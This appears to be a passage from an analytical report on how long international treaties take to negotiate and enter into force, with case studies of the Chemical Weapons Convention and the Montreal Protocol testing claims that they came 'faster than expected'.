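# International agreements that arrived faster than observers expected

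## How a treaty comes into being, and how long it usually takes

A treaty is a written agreement that binds states under international law. Most treaties take years to negotiate and several more to take effect, and diplomats, journalists and scholars generally expect this. But on a few occasions states have settled a text, brought it into force or tightened it sooner than informed people thought possible. Four cases come up most often. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 began to limit the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and states were tightening the limits within a few years. The Chemical Weapons Convention, whose text dates from 1992, bans an entire class of weapons and provides for inspections. The Ottawa Convention of 1997 bans anti-personnel landmines, and the states behind it went ahead without the major military powers. The Paris Agreement on climate change was concluded in December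 2015 and was in force by November 2016.

These four cases may show that informed observers are usually too pessimistic, in which case forecasters should raise their estimates of the chance of new agreements, including one on advanced AI. Or the cases may be lucky exceptions among hundreds of treaties, famous because they were surprising, in which case there is nothing to correct. To judge which explanation is right, we need to know how long treaties usually take, and therefore what has to happen before a treaty binds anyone.

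### From proposal to entry into force

A treaty starts as a proposal from a government, an international organisation or a private body. Who makes the proposal seems to affect how long negotiations take. In *Bargaining over International Multilateral Agreements*, Simonelli (2011) gathered data on the negotiations of 168 agreements and found that their length depended in part on whether a non-state actor had made the first proposal. Opponents can easily stall a treaty at the proposal stage by keeping it off an agenda or asking for another round of study.

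Before formal talks begin, states agree on a mandate to negotiate a stated subject, and each government then tells its delegation what it may accept. Elsig and Milewicz write in *The Politics of Treaty Signature* that government departments at home are responsible for these instructions, approve signature and manage ratification. One ministry that gives its delegates narrow instructions can therefore slow the talks for everyone, because those delegates must refer each new compromise back to the capital.

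During negotiations, delegations propose wording and trade concessions. In the talks on the Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety, a 2000 treaty on genetically modified organisms, the chair compiled the parties' drafts into one document and bracketed the disputed passages. Many of those passages ended up in the final agreement. Any delegation can delay the talks by refusing to agree to remove the brackets around a passage. The talks end with adoption, when the negotiating states settle the final text, which does not yet bind anyone.

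States usually sign a treaty soon after it is adopted. Mazzega's *Environmental ratification moves* found a median of 35 days between adoption and a state's signature across 51 treaties on the environment and the sea. Signing only obliges a state to refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose, so a rush of signatures is weak evidence that ratification will soon follow. In the three months after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the number of signatories to a UN convention against the financing of terrorism rose from 42 to 131, yet many of those states were slow to ratify it. Elsig and Milewicz suggest that diplomats grow attached to a text they helped to write and press their governments to sign it. Their statistical test of 52 treaties concluded between 1990 and 2005 fits that account, since heavier participation in the negotiations was associated with signature but not with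 prompt ratification.

Ratification is a state's formal consent to be bound, usually after approval at home. The term here also covers acceptance, approval and accession (the route for a state that joins without having signed). At this stage, power passes from diplomats to parliaments, opposition parties, interest groups and rival ministries. The United States requires a two-thirds majority in the Senate, the highest bar among democracies according to *Signed but Not Sealed* (Andersson Sundén, Sánchez García and colleagues, 2026). According to the same paper, delay in China comes less from the legislature than from strategic calculation and from bargaining among the foreign ministry, the military and other agencies. Delay is risky because a new government may not want what the old one signed. Brazil signed the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons under Michel Temer, but ratification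 stopped under Jair Bolsonaro and resumed under Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, according to *Leader ideology and state commitment to multilateral treaties* (Vignoli and Onderco, 2024).

Researchers disagree on whether states take longer to ratify demanding treaties. In a database of 128 arms control agreements, Andersson Sundén and colleagues found no significant link between a treaty's design, including the number of its verification mechanisms, and the share of signatories that had failed to ratify it. Using data on 162 countries and 220 environmental agreements from 1950 to 2000, Spilker and Koubi found that precise obligations and strong enforcement deterred ratification. *Treaty legalization, security interests, and ratification of multilateral disarmament treaties*, which covers 1976 to 2020, likewise reports that states are slower to join treaties with a high degree of obligation. These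 last two findings probably deserve more weight, because the arms control result came from a two-day research sprint and its measure covers only signatories, so it misses any state that disliked the terms too much to sign.

A treaty enters into force, and begins to bind the states that have ratified it, once it meets a threshold set in its text. Often this is a number of ratifications followed by a waiting period. Some treaties also require ratification by particular states, any one of which can then keep the treaty from taking effect for everyone. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, adopted in 1996, has such a clause. The US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999, and it was still not in force when the UN Treaty Collection's *Treaties close to achieving universal participation* (2026) appeared.

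After that the parties have to comply, which may require new domestic laws and new international institutions, and a government can delay either. Changing the treaty later normally requires another round of ratification. The Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol, agreed in October 2016, had 173 parties in the UN Treaty Collection's 2026 list, while Vignoli and Onderco count 198 ratifications of the protocol itself. The protocol also allows adjustments, which tighten existing controls for all parties without new ratification. States can also leave. Russia withdrew its ratification of the test ban treaty but not its signature. In 2019 President Trump announced that the United States would abandon the Arms Trade Treaty, which it had signed but never ratified.

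### Rules and forms that change the pace

Elsig and Milewicz note that most multilateral talks take place under international organisations that work by consensus, meaning that a decision passes only if no participating state objects. They see advantages in this rule, because every delegation has a reason to propose text and the others cannot simply ignore it. But it also gives every state a veto, and a state that cares little about the outcome can demand a good deal in return for not using it.

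Adopting a treaty by vote, usually with a two-thirds majority, prevents any single government from vetoing the text. An outvoted government can still decline to ratify, and if its conduct matters to the treaty's aim, it becomes a holdout. A vote can therefore bring adoption forward by years without solving the hardest part of the problem, which is getting holdouts to join.

States can also make an agreement in stages, accepting general duties in a framework convention and leaving specific obligations to later protocols, each of which needs its own ratifications. *Cooperation by Treaty*, by Milewicz and Snidal, lists the years of adoption and entry into force for 66 major treaties, including several such pairs. The UN Framework Convention on Climate Change was adopted in 1992 and took effect in 1994; its Kyoto Protocol was adopted in 1997 but did not take effect until 2005. For ozone, states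 adopted the framework, the Vienna Convention, in 1985 and the Montreal Protocol in 1987, a year before the convention took effect. How fast a protocol seems therefore depends on whether the time is counted from the start of the protocol or of the convention it belongs to.

Governments in a hurry can avoid ratification by issuing a political declaration, which creates no legal obligation. The negotiators of the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran chose a political agreement to avoid needing the US Senate's consent, and the United States later withdrew from it. The declarations on AI from the summits at Bletchley (2023) and Seoul (2024) are also non-binding. Andersson Sundén and colleagues compare them to signatures because they are public, easy to make, and aimed largely at an international audience. A declaration concluded at a two-day summit is not a quick treaty, because it skips the slow steps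 of making one.

### The High Seas Treaty

The High Seas Treaty is a recent example of the whole sequence. It is formally an agreement under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, and it concerns marine life in waters that belong to no state. It provides for protected areas, environmental impact assessments and sharing the benefits of marine genetic resources.

Governments adopted the High Seas Treaty on 19 June 2023 "after nearly two decades of talks", according to IISD's *With 60 ratifications BBNJ agreement to enter into force in January 2026*. It opened for signature that September, and Palau became the first state to ratify it in January 2024. The treaty needed 60 ratifications to enter into force. Sierra Leone and Morocco brought the total to 61 on 19 September 2025, when 145 states had signed. After a 120-day waiting period, the treaty took effect on 17 January 2026. By then, more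 than 80 countries had ratified it, according to IFAW's *High Seas Treaty enters into force, a historic leap for ocean protection* (2026).

The treaty entered into force before its institutions were ready. The commission that the UN General Assembly set up in 2024 to prepare them still had a session planned for March and April 2026, with questions of governance open. The first conference of the parties had to meet within a year of entry into force.

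The United Nations' *Marine Biodiversity Treaty to Enter into Force in January 2026* (2025) quotes Secretary-General António Guterres describing a "rapid pace", by which he meant the roughly 31 months after adoption. Counted from the first talks, the treaty took more than twenty years, and states spent close to nine-tenths of that time agreeing on a text.

### Typical delays

No single figure describes how long a treaty usually takes, partly because researchers measure different things. Mazzega took his dates mostly from the UN's treaty records, for texts adopted between 1958 and 2018, with the status of each as of October 2023. For the 49 treaties with a recorded date of entry into force, the median delay after adoption was 4.42 years, the mean 4.73 and the longest 17.23. States that ratified did so after a median of 5.11 years and a mean of 8.11, with a few very late ratifications raising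 the mean. The median for entry into force is shorter because a treaty takes effect once enough states have ratified it, so the delay depends on the earliest ratifiers and can end before a typical state has acted.

Ratification times vary widely between treaties. Half the parties to the Paris Agreement had ratified it within 328 days of its adoption. The 1997 convention on the uses of international rivers and lakes took 4,812 days, or about thirteen years, to reach the same point.

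The 66 treaties that Milewicz and Snidal list, adopted between 1945 and 2008, entered into force faster. The median gap between adoption and entry into force was three calendar years, though this is rough because the list records only years. Twenty-nine were in force by the second calendar year after adoption. Nine took five years or more, including the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which took twelve, and four were not in force when Milewicz and Snidal compiled the list. Their sample leans towards prominent human rights, security and environmental treaties, many of them open to every state, which may explain part of the difference from Mazzega's longer delays.

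Vignoli and Onderco's study is the broadest, covering 350 treaties deposited with the UN Secretary-General since 1945. They used event history analysis, which estimates how likely a state that has not yet ratified a treaty is to do so in a given year. Unlike a simple average, this method accounts for states that never ratify. In most cases they measured the time from signature. Their model predicts that a state takes about seven years to ratify, with 6.9 years under a left-wing leader and 7.4 under a right-wing one. Democracies were about 18 per cent more likely than other states to ratify in a given year, and ratification was about 17 per cent more likely after the Cold War than before it ended. Ratification took longer where parliament had a role. The permanent members of the Security Council ratified faster than other states, which surprised the researchers.

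These numbers have two gaps. First, an average over treaties in force leaves out the many that failed. By June 1968, only 138 of the 179 multilateral treaties deposited with the Secretary-General had taken effect, according to the UIA, a Brussels institute that catalogues international organisations. Some of the other 41 were no doubt just recent. Second, the delays don't include the years before adoption, which made up most of the time the High Seas Treaty took.

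A base rate is how often a given kind of event has happened in the past, and forecasts usually start from it. A probability forecast gives the chance that an event will happen by a certain date, such as a 10 per cent chance that a treaty will be in force by the end of next year. Checking such forecasts requires many of them, to see whether about one in ten of the events given a 10 per cent chance occurred.

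Forecasters can disagree about the base rate even when they have good records. Suppose someone had asked in June 2023 whether the High Seas Treaty would be in force by the end of 2026. In Milewicz and Snidal's list, 45 of 66 treaties had taken effect by the third calendar year after adoption, which suggests a probability of about two in three. On Mazzega's figures, the median treaty would have taken until late 2027, so entry into force by the end of 2026 was less likely than not. The treaty took effect in January 2026, which would have mildly surprised a careful forecaster who started from Mazzega's figures, but not one who started from Milewicz and Snidal's list.

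## What "faster than expected" means, and the Chemical Weapons Convention as a test

To test a claim that a treaty came "faster than expected", we need to know which period the claim refers to and what somebody had predicted for it. People who make such claims often name neither an event nor a date. They may mean that the talks were short, that ratifications came in quickly or that the treaty achieved its purpose early, and they rarely say who expected it to take longer. Someone who asked in 2023 whether the High Seas Treaty would be in force by the end of 2026, by contrast, had named both an event and a date.

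### Four clocks

A treaty can move quickly at one stage and slowly at another, so it helps to time four periods separately. The negotiation period runs from the start of talks to adoption, and the ratification period from adoption to entry into force. The membership period runs from entry into force until nearly every state has joined, which here means about 180 parties. The results period also starts at entry into force, and it ends when the parties have done what they promised, such as destroying their weapons.

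| Treaty | Talks began | Adopted | In force | Negotiation | Ratification | Membership | Results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | December 1986 | 16 September 1987 | 1 January 1989 | 0.8 years | 1.3 years | about 13 years (around 2002) | 7 years (most industrial countries had given up CFCs by 1996) |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | March 1980 | 3 September 1992 | 29 April 1997 | 12.5 years | 4.7 years | about 9 years (2006) | 26 years (declared stockpiles gone in July 2023) |
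| Ottawa Convention | October 1996 | 18 September 1997 | 1 March 1999 | 1.0 years | 1.4 years | not reached | not reached (parties are still clearing mines) |
| Paris Agreement | December 2011 | 12 December 2015 | 4 November 2016 | 4.0 years | 0.9 years | about 2 years (2018) | too early to say |

The ranking depends on which interval we measure. The Montreal Protocol had the shortest negotiation, but the Paris Agreement entered into force sooner after adoption. The Chemical Weapons Convention was slowest on both measures but reached 180 parties several years faster than the Montreal Protocol. The Ottawa Convention was negotiated and took effect quickly, but it has never come close to universal membership because the United States, Russia and China have stayed out. The Montreal Protocol is well ahead on results, at least if we count the end of CFCs (the main ozone-destroying chemicals) in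 industrial countries and not the recovery of the ozone layer, which will take decades more.

The length of a negotiation also depends heavily on when we say it began. For the Chemical Weapons Convention, the table uses March 1980, when the disarmament conference in Geneva set up a working group. This matches the "12 years of negotiations" on the website of UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. But chemical weapons had been on the conference's agenda since 1968, which would make it 24 years, and negotiators received a mandate to draft a treaty only in 1984, which would make it about eight. All three starting dates are plausible, and anyone who wants to call a treaty quick can pick the latest, so claims about speed should include a starting date.

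### Surprise, and the evidence for it

In this report, surprise means the gap between a dated forecast, stated before the event, and what then happened. If a diplomat said in 1988 that a text would be ready by the end of 1991, and states adopted it in September 1992, the treaty was about eight months late by that forecast, even if it was quick compared with other treaties. The date of the forecast matters too, because expectations change. A treaty that seemed hopeless in 1983 may have seemed nearly finished in 1991, so the same adoption date can surprise someone who stopped following the talks in 1983 but not someone who kept following them.

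A recorded probability is the best evidence of an expectation because it shows exactly how unlikely the forecaster thought the event was. But hardly anyone published numerical forecasts about treaties before the 2010s.

The next measure of expectations is a deadline in the treaty text, which is public and exact, and which all the negotiating governments agreed to. But governments may choose an ambitious deadline to put pressure on themselves and each other, and some treaty dates mark only the earliest that something could happen. A missed deadline therefore shows that events went slower than planned, but the plan may differ from what the planners privately believed.

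Contemporary statements by negotiators, officials and journalists are weaker evidence still. They tend to be vague ("a year or two"), and speakers often have a reason to sound more or less optimistic than they are. A chief negotiator may play down the chance of a quick deal to avoid seeming eager, while a president may announce a tight target to hurry everyone along. Still, a dated quotation shows what someone was willing to say before the outcome was known.

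The weakest evidence is a later recollection that "nobody expected it". This is a claim about everyone, so a single dated forecast to the contrary disproves it. People also remember their past expectations poorly.

Most of the psychological evidence suggests that people looking back understate how surprised they were. Hindsight bias is the tendency to see an event as more predictable after it has happened than it seemed beforehand, and Roese and Vohs (2012), in *Hindsight Bias*, count more than 800 scholarly papers on it. In an early experiment on diplomatic events, Fischhoff and Beyth (1974), in *I Knew It Would Happen*, asked students in Israel to give probabilities for fifteen possible outcomes of each of President Nixon's 1972 trips to Beijing and Moscow, such as his meeting Mao at least once. Some time after each trip, they unexpectedly asked the students to recall the probabilities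 they had given.

For events they believed had happened, about three-quarters of the students remembered giving higher probabilities than they actually had. The share was 67 per cent when the two questionnaires were two weeks apart and 84 per cent when they were three to six months apart. A line fitted to the typical answers for these events gave a remembered probability of 54 per cent when the original estimate was zero. The effect was weaker for events they believed had not happened, where 57 per cent of the students remembered giving lower probabilities than they had.

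FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists three attempts to repeat a related experiment that Fischhoff published in 1975. One succeeded and two failed. That experiment compared people who knew an outcome with people who did not, so the failures don't bear directly on how people remember their own forecasts. The memory finding matches an observation by the CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence that analysts seldom seem surprised by events in the areas they cover, or seldom show it.

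Hindsight can also inflate surprise, so we can't treat a recollection of surprise as unusually good evidence just because the speaker had to overcome the ordinary bias to offer it. Mazursky and Ofir (1990), in *I could never have expected it to happen*, reported that after very unexpected events people recalled having predicted the opposite. Critics objected that the participants had rated the quality of products, not the likelihood of events, so the result is shaky. *The Role of Surprise in Hindsight Bias* suggests that such a reversal could happen because people who cannot recall their forecast use their feeling of surprise to infer how far off it must have been. A retired delegate who has heard for twenty years that a treaty was an astonishing breakthrough may make the same inference and remember more pessimism than anyone expressed at the time.

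Self-interest may add to this. Roese and Vohs describe how people responsible for a failure avoid blame by saying they could never have seen it coming. Successful negotiators have a different reason to say something similar, because they deserve more credit if the prospects were poor when they arrived. We can't tell from a recollection alone which of these distortions affected it, or even whether it overstates or understates the surprise.

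### Geneva, 1968 to 1988

The Chemical Weapons Convention is a useful first test because journalists followed the talks for years and reported what people expected. It was also more ambitious than the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which had banned only the use of poison gas in war. Many of the major powers had reserved the right to use gas against an enemy who used it first. The new convention would also ban making and keeping chemical weapons, and international inspectors would check military sites and civilian chemical plants.

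Inspection was the main obstacle for most of the talks. Kenyon recounts in *Chemical Weapons in the Twentieth Century* that delegations in Geneva submitted some 60 working papers between 1972 and 1978, although the conference never set up a formal negotiating group. Western states insisted on inspections on the ground, and the Soviet bloc rejected them totally. The two superpowers also held their own talks, which ended in 1980 without the joint proposal they had promised. By then, however, they had agreed on much that later went into the treaty, including a ten-year period for destroying stocks.

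The negotiations sped up in 1984. In March, the UN Secretary-General confirmed that mustard gas and nerve agent had been used in the war between Iraq and Iran, which Kenyon credits with giving the talks new urgency. In April, George Bush, then US vice-president, presented a draft treaty in Geneva. According to a chronology by the Federation of American Scientists, the Soviet Union dismissed the draft immediately, but it became the basis for the negotiations. In August 1987, the Soviet foreign minister accepted mandatory challenge inspections, under which one party can demand the inspection of a suspect site in another, which cannot refuse.

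By December 1988, people close to the talks were hopeful. The Christian Science Monitor's *Putting the genie back in the bottle* judged that the world was probably closer to a ban "than anyone would have thought possible even a few years ago". Such statements can give a treaty a reputation for surprising everyone, but this one is a journalist's later summary of what people had thought earlier in the decade, and the journalist doesn't say who thought so or what date they had in mind.

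The same article contains two forecasts. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biochemist who followed the talks closely, predicted an agreement in a year or two, so by the end of 1990 at the latest. Diplomats said that a treaty could emerge within three years, so by the end of 1991. The conference adopted the text in September 1992, about twenty months after Meselson's deadline and eight months after the diplomats'. Both forecasts were too optimistic, though the diplomats weren't badly wrong, since they had said only that a treaty "could" emerge.

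Observers in 1988 were also pessimistic, mostly about verification. General Gerald Watson, who commanded the US Army's chemical school, doubted that anyone could verify the elimination of chemical weapons. US officials also expected Washington to retreat from its own proposal for inspections "anywhere", because it would have let Soviet inspectors into CIA headquarters. Washington did retreat, which later helped make a compromise possible.

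### From the first superpower accords to a final text

In February 1989, Max Friedersdorf, the chief US negotiator, told the Los Angeles Times that no quick resolution was in sight and that a meaningful treaty could not be ready before the end of 1990 (*Geneva Disarmament Talks Open With Focus on Chemical Weapons*, 1989). He called verification a "tremendous problem" and said he could not recommend a treaty to Congress with the procedures then proposed. After the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on key issues in July, he still saw no "reason to be euphoric" (*The World*, Los Angeles Times, 1989). Negotiators have reasons to sound cautious, but his caution was justified, since the text arrived about twenty months after the earliest date he had considered possible.

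In September 1989 Bush, by then president, offered at the UN to cut US chemical weapons by more than 80 per cent if the Soviet Union came down to the same level, and Moscow accepted. On 1 June 1990, he and Mikhail Gorbachev signed an agreement in Washington to destroy chemical weapons and stop producing them, with inspections to confirm the destruction. They also promised to work towards the wider treaty.

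One remaining obstacle was that the United States wanted to keep a small reserve of chemical weapons after the treaty took effect, so that it could retaliate in kind against a state that had stayed outside. Most delegations in Geneva strongly disliked this, and only the Soviet Union supported it. In his *Statement on Chemical Weapons* of 13 May 1991, shortly after the Gulf War, Bush (1991) gave up the right to retaliate in kind from the day the treaty took effect. He also committed the United States unconditionally to destroying all its stocks within ten years of that day, and called for a target date for finishing the talks. His administration aimed to finish them within twelve months.

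In The Christian Science Monitor's *International Chemical-Arms Ban Draws Closer*, Lee Feinstein of the Arms Control Association, a Washington research group, called the announcement a major breakthrough but said the twelve-month deadline would be difficult to meet. The article also noted that the United States was partly removing obstacles it had created. This seems right, and it suggests that when one powerful government is causing much of the delay, a change in its position can suddenly advance stalled talks more than years of drafting.

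The last big dispute was over challenge inspections. The British had proposed "managed access", which would let a state cover sensitive equipment or admit inspectors only to randomly chosen parts of a building. In July 1991 the United States, Britain, Australia and Japan put forward a joint draft on these inspections. In March 1992 Gareth Evans, the Australian foreign minister, presented a complete treaty text with compromises on the outstanding issues. It differed from the American position on several important points, but the United States welcomed it as a way to finish the negotiations that year. In June Adolf Ritter von Wagner, the German diplomat who chaired the negotiating committee, presented his own full text, in which he wrote compromises where the delegations still disagreed. The United States accepted his draft on 23 July, and on 7 August he offered a package of changes to satisfy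 other members.

In his *Statement by Press Secretary Fitzwater on the Chemical Weapons Convention*, issued on 7 August, Fitzwater (1992) said the treaty had been completed that day, twelve weeks after Bush's deadline. The conference formally adopted the text on 3 September. Feinstein had been right by a narrow margin.

The convention's negotiations did not finish sooner than expected. The forecasts from 1988 were too early, negotiators missed the American deadline of 1991, and Friedersdorf's warning against haste was sound. People may well have been more pessimistic in the early 1980s, when Moscow still refused on-site inspections, but I know of no dated forecast from that period to compare with the outcome. The content of the treaty probably did surprise people. The Soviet government had totally rejected on-site inspection in the 1970s but accepted a very strong form of it by 1987, and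 a West European ambassador told the Monitor in 1988 that no one had ever attempted such a complex multilateral treaty. People can easily misremember surprise at the treaty's terms as surprise at its timing.

### Signed in 1993, in force in 1997

The convention opened for signature in Paris on 13 January 1993, and 130 states signed it within the first two days, according to ADST, an American association that collects diplomats' recollections. Perry Robinson and Meselson (1993), in *The 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention*, give a slightly lower figure of 125 for the whole three-day ceremony. But signing was the easy part, and even opponents of the treaty had expected the United States to sign. In *The Chemical Weapons Treaty* (1992), the Heritage Foundation considered it all but certain that Bush would sign if he won re-election and had little doubt that Bill Clinton would too. It urged the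 Senate to refuse its consent.

The treaty was to enter into force 180 days after the 65th ratification, but no sooner than two years after it opened for signature. The earliest possible date was therefore 13 January 1995, which required 65 states to ratify by the middle of July 1994. Far fewer had ratified by then. Stock records in *The Chemical Weapons Convention* that only Fiji, Mauritius, the Seychelles and Sweden had ratified by the end of 1993. Signatories were still working out the detailed inspection procedures and building the organisation that would carry them out, and Stock warned that unnecessarily detailed discussion could slow the process.

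Hungary deposited the 65th ratification on 31 October 1996, and the convention took effect on 29 April 1997, more than 27 months after the earliest possible date. The US government had sent the convention to the Senate in November 1993 but ratified it only on 25 April 1997, four days before it took effect. By then, Hungary's ratification had already fixed the date, so the senators could decide only whether the United States would be a member from the start.

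January 1995 is a weak benchmark because the convention's text gives it as the earliest possible date for entry into force, not as a forecast. But the convention doesn't look quick compared with other treaties either. It took 4.7 years from adoption to entry into force, slightly more than the median of 4.4 years in Mazzega's sample and well above the three calendar years in Milewicz and Snidal's.

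### Members and stockpiles

The convention did better at attracting members. It had 87 parties when it took effect and about 180 nine years later. It now has 193, according to the Arms Control Association. Israel has signed but not ratified it, and Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan have done neither.

Observers had worried that some states would stay out. In 1988 the Monitor pointed out that Iraq, Israel, Libya and Syria had chemical weapons and no seat at the talks, and at the end of 1993 Stock listed the members of the Arab League and North Korea among the states that had refused to sign for political reasons or had not signed. Libya joined in 2004, Iraq in 2009 and Syria in 2013. Someone who shared the worries of 1993 would probably have been pleasantly surprised, but neither source contains a forecast of how many states would join by a given date, so we can't measure the surprise. Joining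 did not guarantee compliance. *The Chemical Weapons Convention was a long time in the making* (Walker, 2022) describes Syria's persistent use of chemical weapons against its own citizens as a threat to the integrity of the treaty.

We have much better evidence about the destruction of weapons, because the convention set a deadline. Parties had ten years from entry into force, until April 2007, and could get an extension of up to five years, until April 2012. Russia finished in 2017. The United States finished in July 2023, completing the destruction of all the stockpiles that parties had declared, sixteen years after the original deadline and eleven after the extended one.

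Earlier American plans had been even more optimistic. In 1991 the US Army, on instructions from Congress, planned to destroy its old chemical weapons by 1999. The Monitor reported then that opposition to the planned incinerators was especially heated around the Blue Grass depot in Kentucky, where many people had moved in. Workers destroyed the last American chemical weapon at that depot in 2023.

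The convention did not beat a dated expectation on any of the four measures. Its text came somewhat later than informed people had predicted, it took effect more than two years after the earliest possible date, and the destruction of stockpiles ran far past the deadline. Only its membership may have grown faster than people expected, but the evidence is too vague to tell. Walker, who joined the British Foreign Office's arms control research unit in 1985, remembers the treaty as "a long time in the making". Its reputation for speed probably comes from the fifteen months between Bush's announcement in May 1991 and the finished text in August 1992, although the effort had begun in 1968.

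## The Montreal Protocol: a modest treaty tightened quickly

Unlike the Chemical Weapons Convention, the Montreal Protocol was several years ahead of one of the dates people had set for it. Governments adopted it in 1987, as they had said in 1985 they hoped to, but then tightened it surprisingly quickly. The 1987 text required industrial countries to halve their use of CFCs by the late 1990s. By 1992, the parties had agreed that these countries would give up CFCs altogether by 1996.

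### From hypothesis to treaty

CFCs cooled refrigerators, propelled aerosol sprays, blew plastic foam and cleaned circuit boards. Benedick (2005), in *The Case of the Montreal Protocol*, recalled that they had seemed ideal because they were stable, non-toxic, non-flammable and fairly cheap. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that this stability was dangerous. Almost nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks CFCs down, so they drift up into the stratosphere, where radiation splits them and frees chlorine. The chlorine destroys ozone in a chain reaction, and each atom can break up more than 100,000 ozone molecules. A thinner ozone layer lets through more ultraviolet light, which causes skin cancer and cataracts and damages crops.

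Manufacturers fought the hypothesis. *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (Andersen, Sherman and colleagues, 2018) describes full-page newspaper advertisements that questioned the science, and a trade magazine that suggested the two chemists were Soviet agents. But SC Johnson and a few other American companies began selling CFC-free sprays and advertising against their competitors. Nearly all the rest had switched by 1978, when the United States banned non-essential uses of CFCs in aerosols. Canada and Sweden also passed bans, while most of Europe made no change.

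The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) adopted a plan for international research in 1977. In 1981 governments decided to draft a framework convention, which they adopted as the Vienna Convention on 22 March 1985. It committed its parties to cooperate on research and exchange information, but it set no limits on any chemical and mentioned CFCs only in an annex. Two months later, scientists from the British Antarctic Survey reported that ozone over their station at Halley Bay in early spring was about 40 per cent lower than in the 1960s, a loss that became known as the "ozone hole".

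Talks on a protocol opened in Geneva on 1 December 1986. Twenty-four countries and the European Community signed the text in Montreal on 16 September 1987, and it took effect on 1 January 1989.

The Montreal Protocol took more than five years, counted from when the working group that drafted it began. In UNEP's *Facing a Distant Threat*, a speech from March 1985, agency head Mostafa Tolba thanked the group, which had met seven times in three years to draft both the convention and the protocol. The figure of nine months, which would be very short for a treaty of this kind, covers only the final stage of talks, starting in Geneva in December 1986. The American delegation called that meeting the first round of "resumed" negotiations. Delegates already had years of drafts and scientific meetings behind them.

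The ratification period is easier to judge because the protocol set 1 January 1989 as the earliest date on which it could take effect. To meet that date, it needed at least eleven ratifications from parties that together accounted for two-thirds of the world's 1986 consumption, and the Vienna Convention had to be in force. The convention took effect on 22 September 1988, according to the United Nations' *The 1985 Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer* (1985), and enough large consumers ratified the protocol in time. It therefore entered into force on the first possible day, unlike the Chemical Weapons Convention.

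### What people expected between 1985 and 1987

Along with the convention, governments in Vienna passed a resolution authorising UNEP to call a conference to adopt a protocol on CFCs "if possible in 1987", according to the text published by Overheid.nl, a Dutch government site. This is the best evidence of whether the signing date was expected. The resolution expressed a hope rather than a forecast, but it shows that a treaty in 1987 did not surprise the governments that had planned for it.

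Those governments may not have expected strict limits. On 28 March 1985, the British minister William Waldegrave told Parliament that the convention set up a framework for a range of possible measures "fully compatible with the Community's environment policy" (Hansard, 1985). Britain then strongly opposed meaningful controls on CFCs, so a minister who described the convention this way probably didn't expect it to lead to deep cuts soon.

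The U.S. State Department's *Telegram From the Embassy in France to Multiple Recipients* (1986) gives the American delegation's account of the first round. UNEP had expected 55 governments, but only 25 came, and China, India and Nigeria were among those missing. Delegates narrowed but did not resolve their differences over which chemicals to control, how strictly and how soon. The European Community, supported by Japan, asked to move the next session from February to April. The Soviet delegation wanted to wait until UNEP's governing council had met in June, which would have left only about three months before the Montreal conference. Tolba had to decide, and the session went ahead in February.

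Even so, the Americans were encouraged. They thought the European Community, Japan and the Soviet Union were ready to move from their earlier positions, and they had found "unexpectedly strong" support among the few developing countries present. They agreed with a Washington Post editorial that "all the movement is in the right direction". Their mild optimism was probably sincere, because they reported the setbacks too, even though a delegation reporting home has some reason to present its week as a success.

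On 1 May 1987, the Los Angeles Times reported that delegates expected to sign an agreement in Montreal in September. Their draft would freeze CFCs in 1990 at 1986 levels and cut emissions by 20 per cent by 1992. They did sign in September, but the final text brought the freeze forward to July 1989, delayed the 20 per cent cut to July 1993 and added a second cut, to 50 per cent, from July 1998.

Benedick, the chief US negotiator, had much gloomier recollections. In 2005 he told a Senate committee that when the talks began "few gamblers would have wagered that they could succeed". In a 2001 address to physicists, he had said only that few observers in 1986 and 1987 thought governments could agree on any *strong* controls. This narrower claim fits the record better. People expected a treaty in 1987, but in April they expected a weaker one than they got. The broader claim deserves less weight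 because it is a successful negotiator's later memory.

Not everyone thought the final text was strong. Time's *A Breath of Fresh Air* called the accord a milestone but complained that nations had been slow to reach a consensus. Meadows (1987), an American environmental scientist, welcomed it in October as "a true international achievement" but said it might be "too little, too late". She put the actual reduction at 30 to 40 per cent over ten years, probably because the text made allowances for developing countries and others. She also calculated that atmospheric chlorine pollution would rise by about a quarter even if every party complied.

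### Did the ozone hole bring about the treaty?

Participants disagree about how much the discovery of the ozone hole influenced the negotiations. Robert Reinstein, who negotiated several of the main articles for the United States, told ADST that it was one of the big events affecting the talks. IISD's *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy* likewise says that it spurred governments on from the Vienna Convention to the protocol. But Benedick, from the same delegation as Reinstein, testified that most scientists at the time considered the hole an anomaly that didn't fit their models of ozone depletion and might have had natural causes. He was arguing that governments should act before the science is certain, so he had a reason to stress how uncertain it had been.

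Contemporary reporting supports him on this point. The Christian Science Monitor's *Geneva meeting on ozone focuses efforts to set world standards*, published on the last day of the first round, describes an open scientific dispute. Members of an American expedition to Antarctica had concluded that chemical processes involving CFCs were probably thinning the ozone, though they had no definite explanation. Two NASA scientists who had edited a journal issue on the problem replied that no one had established a clear link to man-made pollution. They argued that chemistry alone could not explain how ozone moved around the region with the seasons, and that there had been more ozone in 1986 than in 1985.

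Governments passed the resolution setting 1987 as their target in March 1985, and British scientists published their findings on the ozone hole that May, so the hole cannot explain the target date either. The first results from a larger expedition, which found the worst seasonal loss yet, came out about two weeks after the signing.

The ozone hole may still have mattered outside the negotiations. Joseph Farman, one of its discoverers, confidently blamed CFCs at news conferences, though his data did not prove they were the cause. NASA's images of the depleted area also made an invisible problem easy to picture. This publicity could well have pushed ministers towards stricter limits than their officials had planned, and the text did grow stricter between April and September 1987. But the American and European negotiators also had commercial reasons to change their positions, so nobody can say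 how much of the change was due to the hole.

The case for unexpected speed is much clearer after the signing. In March 1988, an international panel of scientists reported that ozone over the populated parts of the northern hemisphere had declined by a small but significant amount between 1969 and 1986. The panel also found CFCs and halons (related chemicals used in fire extinguishers) responsible for the losses over Antarctica. Governments then had strong evidence that the limits they had just agreed to were too weak.

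### How the protocol works

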